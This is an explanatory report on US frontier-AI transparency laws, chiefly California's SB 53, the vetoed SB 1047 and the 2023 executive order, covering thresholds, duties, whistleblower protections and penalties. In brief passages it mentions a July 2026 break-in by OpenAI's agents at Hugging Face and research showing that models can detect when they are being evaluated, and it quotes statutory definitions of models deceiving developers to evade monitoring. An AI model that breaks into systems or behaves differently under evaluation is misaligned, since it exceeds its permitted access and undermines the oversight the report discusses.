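# US transparency rules for frontier AI developers and what they mean for companies that use the models

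## What frontier-AI transparency rules are and whom they bind

Frontier-AI transparency rules are laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they handle the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted such laws. They require developers to write down their safety practices, follow them, publish most of what they write, and report serious incidents to a state agency. None of them requires a government to approve a model before its release.

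The laws define catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model could do this by, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge. The laws do not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or ordinary chatbot mistakes, which fall under other laws or none.

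Lawmakers largely agree on what a developer should do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine schemes, including state bills, the European Union's code of practice and the industry's own commitments. All nine included four elements: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce those risks. The schemes differ much more on which models and companies to cover, which in the US depends on one number.

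### The compute threshold

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is any model at the current state of the art. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Because such a list changes every few months and a statute needs a firmer definition, the three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

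An operation is one basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Sexton compares it to moving beads on an abacus, so training compute is roughly the number of times the beads move. Training compute is a total for all of training, not a speed, although some writers expand FLOPs as operations "per second".

Engineers estimate the total with a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

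Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the text it learns from. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so two operations become six. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and then only the active ones count.)

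Training a model with one trillion parameters, all active, on 17 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, which is just over the threshold. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of an Nvidia H100, would need more than 3,000 years for that. Twenty thousand such chips running at half that rate would need about four months. The formula leaves out any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which also count toward the threshold under the statutes.

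The main advantage of defining frontier models by the number of computing operations used in training is that a developer knows roughly how many a training run will use before it starts, because it has to secure the chips. Nobody knows for certain what the finished model can do until someone tests it. The California legislature evidently had this in mind when it wrote *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute is also a workable proxy for capability, and a high threshold spares smaller companies behind the frontier, which was one of the legislature's stated aims.

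Outsiders can only estimate which models exceed the compute threshold, because developers mostly keep the compute figures for their newest models private. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found that three models were above the threshold in May 2026, namely xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That count is almost certainly too low, since it includes no Anthropic models, yet New York expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to register as large developers of frontier models, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The number is also growing. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027, and Sexton gives a projection of 239 by 2030. If these projections are right, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will soon cover many ordinary ones.

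A low-cost model with dangerous abilities could also stay below 10^26 operations and so fall outside the state laws. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, though CSIS notes that the full cost, including earlier work, seems to have been much higher. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this problem by setting the threshold for its strictest duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and by letting the EU's AI Office designate a model below that threshold as risky. California gave no agency that power. Its Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt one. Sexton would go further than either and have a federal body define the frontier by capability.

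### Developers, resellers and downstream companies

Suppose a bank builds its website's chat assistant on Claude, Anthropic's model, and rents access to the model through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. Anthropic is the developer because it trained the model. Amazon is the cloud reseller because it offers the model to its own cloud customers and bills the bank for using it. The bank is the downstream company, an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own work or products. The bank's customers may not know that the assistant uses Claude.

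In this example, the state laws bind Anthropic. SB 53 places duties on frontier developers that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, not on companies that only resell or use one. CSIS reads New York's law the same way and finds that Illinois adds obligations only for the outside evaluators who check developers. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises that buying or using third-party AI does not automatically make a business, such as the bank, a frontier developer. But a company that retrains a model on a large scale has to look more closely at whether it has become one.

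A company's role depends on the model, so one company can hold several roles. Amazon trains its own models, and it would have a developer's duties for any trained using more than 10^26 operations. If the bank had bought access directly from Anthropic, there would be no reseller, and the bank's position under SB 53 would be the same.

A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Smaller frontier developers have duties too. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model and to report serious incidents. Summaries of the laws often omit this lower tier. CSIS, for example, describes SB 53 as covering only developers above the revenue threshold. The difference affects few companies for now, since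 not many can pay for a training run of this size without large revenues, though a well-funded start-up with little to sell yet is an obvious exception.

A developer's location makes little difference to whether the laws apply. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the state's law, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Under Mondaq's interpretation, all three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

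### Four kinds of duty

"Transparency" is a loose word for these rules, because much of the information they require never becomes public. The duties are easier to understand when sorted by who receives the information.

Some of the required disclosures are public. A large frontier developer must post a frontier AI framework on its website, explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments. Developers may remove trade secrets and passages that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

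Other information goes to the government in confidence. In California, frontier developers report critical safety incidents, a few kinds of serious event defined in the statute, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including use before release. The legislature exempted these reports and summaries from the state's public records law, reasoning that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The public gets an annual summary with the details aggregated and the names removed. If Anthropic filed a report about the model behind the bank's assistant, the bank could not obtain it through a records request.

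In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows the law and its own framework, so the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. California instead requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model.

California's SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the companies that buy its model about incidents or changes to its safety framework. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build those models into their own products. Under SB 53, a downstream company has to rely on the published documents and negotiate for anything more. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the state laws will reshape vendor contracts,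 purchasing checks and incident planning, even though they impose no duties on ordinary business users. That seems likely, since a buyer can now ask about specific commitments that the developer has made in public. But the effect depends on the buyer's bargaining power, and a regional bank has less of it than a large government agency.

### State law, federal law and preemption

US states can pass laws on most subjects without waiting for Congress, so California could regulate AI developers when no federal statute did. Under the Constitution, however, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Courts can also infer preemption, typically because a company could not obey both laws, because the state law would obstruct Congress's aims,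 or because federal regulation of the subject leaves no room for the states. A federal agency can preempt state law too, but only with authority from Congress. Congress can also set a minimum standard and let stricter state laws stand. California's SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, and it overrides city and county rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025.

No federal statute has yet displaced the state laws on frontier models. The main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the administration has no power to preempt state law through such measures.

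People disagree about whether Congress should preempt state AI laws. At a December 1 panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would burden smaller businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments give federal lawmakers something to build on. Schruers's concern applies less to frontier models than to AI law in general. The three state laws share a threshold and most of their definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonized, forming a de facto national standard. They also impose almost no obligations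 on smaller businesses. The remaining differences, mainly in reporting deadlines and audits, affect companies with large legal departments.

### What is in force on December 5, 2026

In force:

- California's SB 53, since January 1, 2026.

Taking effect on January 1, 2027:

- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026. Some of its duties start only on January 1, 2028.

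Only proposed:

- The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. One of its two sponsors was still reworking it at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- A Federal Trade Commission policy statement on state AI laws, on which the commission voted to seek comment on July 1, 2026.
- Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630, both still under discussion when CSIS closed its survey in June 2026.
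- A Utah bill that Fiefia withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to bring back in the coming session.

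## The 2023 federal reporting order and California's vetoed SB 1047

The duties now in state law began as voluntary safety commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, share information about risks with governments and one another, and publish reports on each new model's abilities and limits. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended to follow them until laws on the same subjects took effect. No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies complied.

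### Reports to the Commerce Department

President Biden made some of this compulsory on October 30, 2023. His order on AI, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, quotes the definition: a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the order used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

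A company above the threshold had to tell the department about its current and planned training runs, who held the resulting weights, and how it protected both from intruders. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Until federal guidance on testing existed, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on a few named dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster at that cutoff could reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed.

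The order did not require developers to publish any of this, and it gave no official the power to stop a release.

Biden could impose these duties without Congress because he relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, according to the law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). That Korean War-era law lets a president speed up and expand the supply of goods and services for national defense and collect information from industry. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the act to compel reports from leading developers. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never issued a final version.

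President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department was no longer directed to collect the reports, and developers no longer had a general federal duty to submit safety test results. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to use it again to require reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of the old order's tasks resemble those in a 2026 order, which relies on voluntary oversight of advanced models. The threshold of 10^26 operations survived the revocation because California's legislators had already copied it into a bill.

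### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed both houses of the California Legislature in late August 2024. He called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill went well beyond those commitments.

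SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. The harms it aimed to prevent included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

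SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before starting to train such a model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for these harms and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The bill made senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol. It also required the developer to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to California's attorney general on request.

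The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the model's training and every running copy the developer controlled. It had to consider whether switching a model off could disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

SB 1047's most restrictive provision would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling one of the listed harms. The ban also covered internal use other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company could not have used such a model to write its own software. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without applying for a permit, but they would have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests.

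SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor to check a developer's compliance every year from 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and assessed the developer's internal controls as well as its paperwork. The developer would have published a redacted audit report. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

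Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The definition covered theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of safety controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event demonstrably increased the risk of one of the listed harms. That wording would arguably have covered the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

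The attorney general would have enforced the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. Following its own protocol would have helped a developer in court, but a judge would also have considered the protocol's quality, including how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

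Other provisions of SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have had to approve any change a state agency made to the compute thresholds.

### The fight over the bill and the veto

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that promises without penalties were too weak for harms on this scale. Anthropic, which had got many of the amendments it asked for, told the governor in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation"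 and put the state's position as a global hub at risk (CalChamber, 2024).

Developers that publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta did, worried about liability. The bill's duty of care covered "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned versions. A developer could therefore have been liable for some of what others did with its model after it could no longer stop them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that summer that this liability would harm open-source development and academic research.

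Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only law might be warranted.

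Wiener replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. He had a point, because if small models could be dangerous too, the obvious remedy was to cover more models. The complaint about basic functions is also weaker than it sounds, because the bill's duties concerned only extreme harms and would have added nothing specific for a customer-service chatbot, for example.

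Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of where a company deploys a model. SB 53 requires a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold to write some documents, whereas SB 1047 would also have imposed annual audits and a duty of care that a court could enforce. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the wider shift in state bills from liability toward transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. That explains the difference between the two California bills better than the veto message does.

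### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to help the state find a workable approach. Their group released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It proposed principles based on "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on developers' expertise while making sure others can check their claims.

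Bommasani and colleagues started from what an international panel of AI experts had called the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for stronger evidence may be unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities. The researchers recommended policies that produce evidence while in force, such as publication requirements, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

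The California Report on Frontier AI Policy could not rely on the kind of controlled trials that guide medical policy, so it also counted historical cases, simulations and reasoned prediction as evidence. It noted that one does not have to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. It used the tobacco industry to show that suppressing independent research can deprive consumers of informed choices and weaken state policy for years. It cited the oil industry's internal knowledge of climate risks as a reason for outsiders to assess companies' claims. It did not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

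They also cited pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as cases where rules had supported both innovation and public trust. These are odd precedents for a policy based mainly on disclosure, since building codes and seat-belt laws require specific actions. The report's case for disclosure rests more on the immaturity of AI safety science than on these precedents.

Bommasani and colleagues found that the evidence of danger from AI had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Much of this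 evidence came from documents the companies had chosen to publish, which supports the argument that disclosure informs policy. It also means the state was learning about the risks largely from the companies it was considering regulating.

Several of the recommendations became law within months. Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing, then added publication and incident-reporting duties after the report came out. The version Newsom signed includes these duties and extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's annual review of definitions follows the report's advice to keep thresholds adaptable.

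For verification, Bommasani and colleagues had recommended third-party evaluation and legal protection (a safe harbor) for outside researchers who test models. SB 53 does not require outside evaluation or provide a safe harbor.

### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure suits a government that does not yet know what good safety practice looks like. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Safety testing is an example. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so tests may understate the risks of a model in real use. If a statute had required the tests used in 2024, companies would have had to keep running them after researchers discovered this problem.

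Disclosure can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. A company that has to publish its safety framework and follow it takes a legal risk when it ignores the framework, even though the state did not write it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability while building the evidence for later regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) makes a similar argument and adds that California still needs to go beyond SB 53, with a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. The paper is sympathetic to the law, and its many co-authors include Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, and others who worked on the California Report.

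Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposed proposals to make SB 53 a model for federal law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without third-party verification the state will catch only fairly egregious violations, and that the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise. A developer could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, or drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its policy.

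The first complaint is hard to answer because outsiders can read a framework but cannot see whether engineers ran the tests it describes. The tobacco and oil cases in the California Report concern companies whose public statements differed from what they knew. Whistleblowers help only if someone inside notices a problem and is willing to speak up. An annual audit would be a more regular check, which is why Illinois adopted one.

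However, an audit does not address the second complaint. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company can comply fully with a weak standard. Supporters of disclosure expect publicity to prevent weak standards, since a framework that promised nothing would alarm customers, journalists and legislators. Publicity may deter companies from publishing a blatantly empty document, but it is less likely to deter them from publishing one that sounds rigorous and still lets them decide what counts as an acceptable risk.

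SB 1047 offered a different remedy. It would have left developers free to design their own tests and safeguards, much as SB 53 does, so "prescriptive" is a slightly misleading word for it. But it would have let a court decide whether the result amounted to reasonable care. This approach avoids writing technical rules into a statute when they will soon be outdated. However, a developer might not learn what the law required until after something had gone wrong, when a judge compared its precautions with those of its competitors.

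## California's SB 53

SB 53 contains no enforceable duty to take reasonable care. The Legislature wrote in the act's opening findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the binding sections require only documents, reports and truthful statements. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12, 2025, and the Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 the next day, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

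### Who and what the act covers

The act defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (calculations on whole numbers or decimals). The total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

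Those words leave it unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must add the original developer's computing to its own. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen extensively and might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, so its duties can begin months before the model is finished. The $500 million test for large developers counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates, including any company that controls it. A lab with no income is therefore a large developer if its parent company has gross revenue above $500 million.

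Lists of the companies that meet these tests differ, probably because most compute figures are private. In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as covered. Four months later *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the AI law research group LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

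A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, such as by selling access or posting the weights for download. Giving the model to an outside lab mainly for testing does not count as deployment, nor does letting the company's own staff use it.

A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and it can come from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. Besides exceeding 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

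- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

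LawAI points out that this definition excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however much damage it does. The line could be hard to draw in practice, since a hacker may pick the target and leave an AI agent to do everything else. LawAI also worries that, because of the words "single incident", a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate places at different times might never count as a catastrophic risk.

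A critical safety incident, which a developer has to report, is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

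Only the deception category can require a report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign spy copied a company's best model, SB 53 would not require the company to report it until someone was hurt. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face also fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must follow its frontier AI framework as well as publish it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

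- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
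- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The company decides the content. The bill prescribes no particular standards and asks developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written shortly before the final vote.

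ARI adds that the act does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. That is true of the statute alone, but if the company's framework promises to withdraw or restrict such a model, the company must keep that promise, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does nothing. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to make few or vague promises.

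Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can follow a weaker rule for up to a month before the public learns of it. The act sets no standard for the justification.

### Transparency reports, redactions and false statements

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives:

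- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A small developer could fit this on one page without mentioning safety.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put these summaries in a system card, the longer technical document that most leading developers already publish with a new model. The act does not define "substantially modified", so large developers set their own test in their frameworks, and smaller developers, which don't need a framework, have to use their judgment.

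Developers that redact a published document must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act gives no state official the right to inspect it. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for the full version. Business groups objected even to the milder rule because they wanted no duty to publish sensitive material, rather than a duty to justify each redaction.

The act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. It seems to apply to blog posts and interviews as well, because its wording is not limited to the required documents. The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

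### Confidential reports to the state

The Assembly committee noted that the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release. A transparency report comes too late for those risks, so large developers send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of any internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. Only OES staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries.

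This provision requires an assessment only indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company assesses internal-use risk and the company must then do what it described.

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency, and need not be OES. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) incorrectly describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers and OES as the recipient of urgent notices.

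An incident report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. Developers can amend it as they learn more. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but Cal OES only has to review the reports from developers.

The act does not define "discover," which may cause trouble. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to decide in advance what the word means. A company might start counting when an engineer notices something odd in a log, or only when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition, and those dates could be weeks apart.

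OES and the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But LawAI observes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

The act also lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. Developers can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but those that choose it and fail to meet it violate California law. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so designating one could spare companies duplicate paperwork but leave the state without direct access to the information. OpenAI had asked for much more, telling Newsom that compliance with federal or international frameworks should count as compliance with state rules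 in general.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can take the concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but the list does not include journalists.

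Other employees have narrower protection. California's general whistleblower law already covers any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or to a supervisor, and that now includes violations of SB 53. An accountant who learned that the company had concealed an incident could report it safely, but SB 53 would probably not protect the accountant for warning that a lawful project might kill thousands of people. Contractors generally have neither protection, which matters because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

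Who counts as a covered employee is also uncertain. LawAI thinks the term could include only the few people on a catastrophic-risk team, or a large share of a lab's staff, since anyone in information security helps protect model weights. The whistleblower sections are broader than the rest of the act in two ways. They apply to foundation models of any size, and their definition of an incident includes weight theft that causes only property loss.

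SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before it causes harm. The San Francisco Public Press compared the law with whistleblower rules in aviation, car manufacturing and railroads and classed it as offering no protection before harm occurs, which is wrong for these employees. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy made a better criticism, that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to predict damage on the scale the law covers. This slightly overstates the problem, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. Still, an engineer who fears a serious accident may not know whether it would injure 20 people or 60, and might stay quiet.

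Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must send the reporting employee monthly updates and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punished them.

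An employee who sues must first show that protected activity probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and can award attorney's fees to a successful employee. The employee's right to damages is less clear. LawAI expects damages to be available, while Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the act for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over the question. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

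### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a bank whose supplier ignored its own framework could not sue under this provision.

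SB 53's penalty section covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

SB 53's penalty, at most $1 million, is for breaching the act's duties, not for causing deaths. The San Francisco Public Press therefore misdescribed it by dividing the maximum by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. A developer that caused a disaster could owe nothing under the act if it had followed its framework and reported on time, but it could still face lawsuits under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

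### One model from training to release

Suppose a company called Alder, which had $700 million in revenue in 2025, trains its first frontier model, Alder 2, using 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Date | Event | Alder's duty under SB 53 | Same duty for a smaller frontier developer? |
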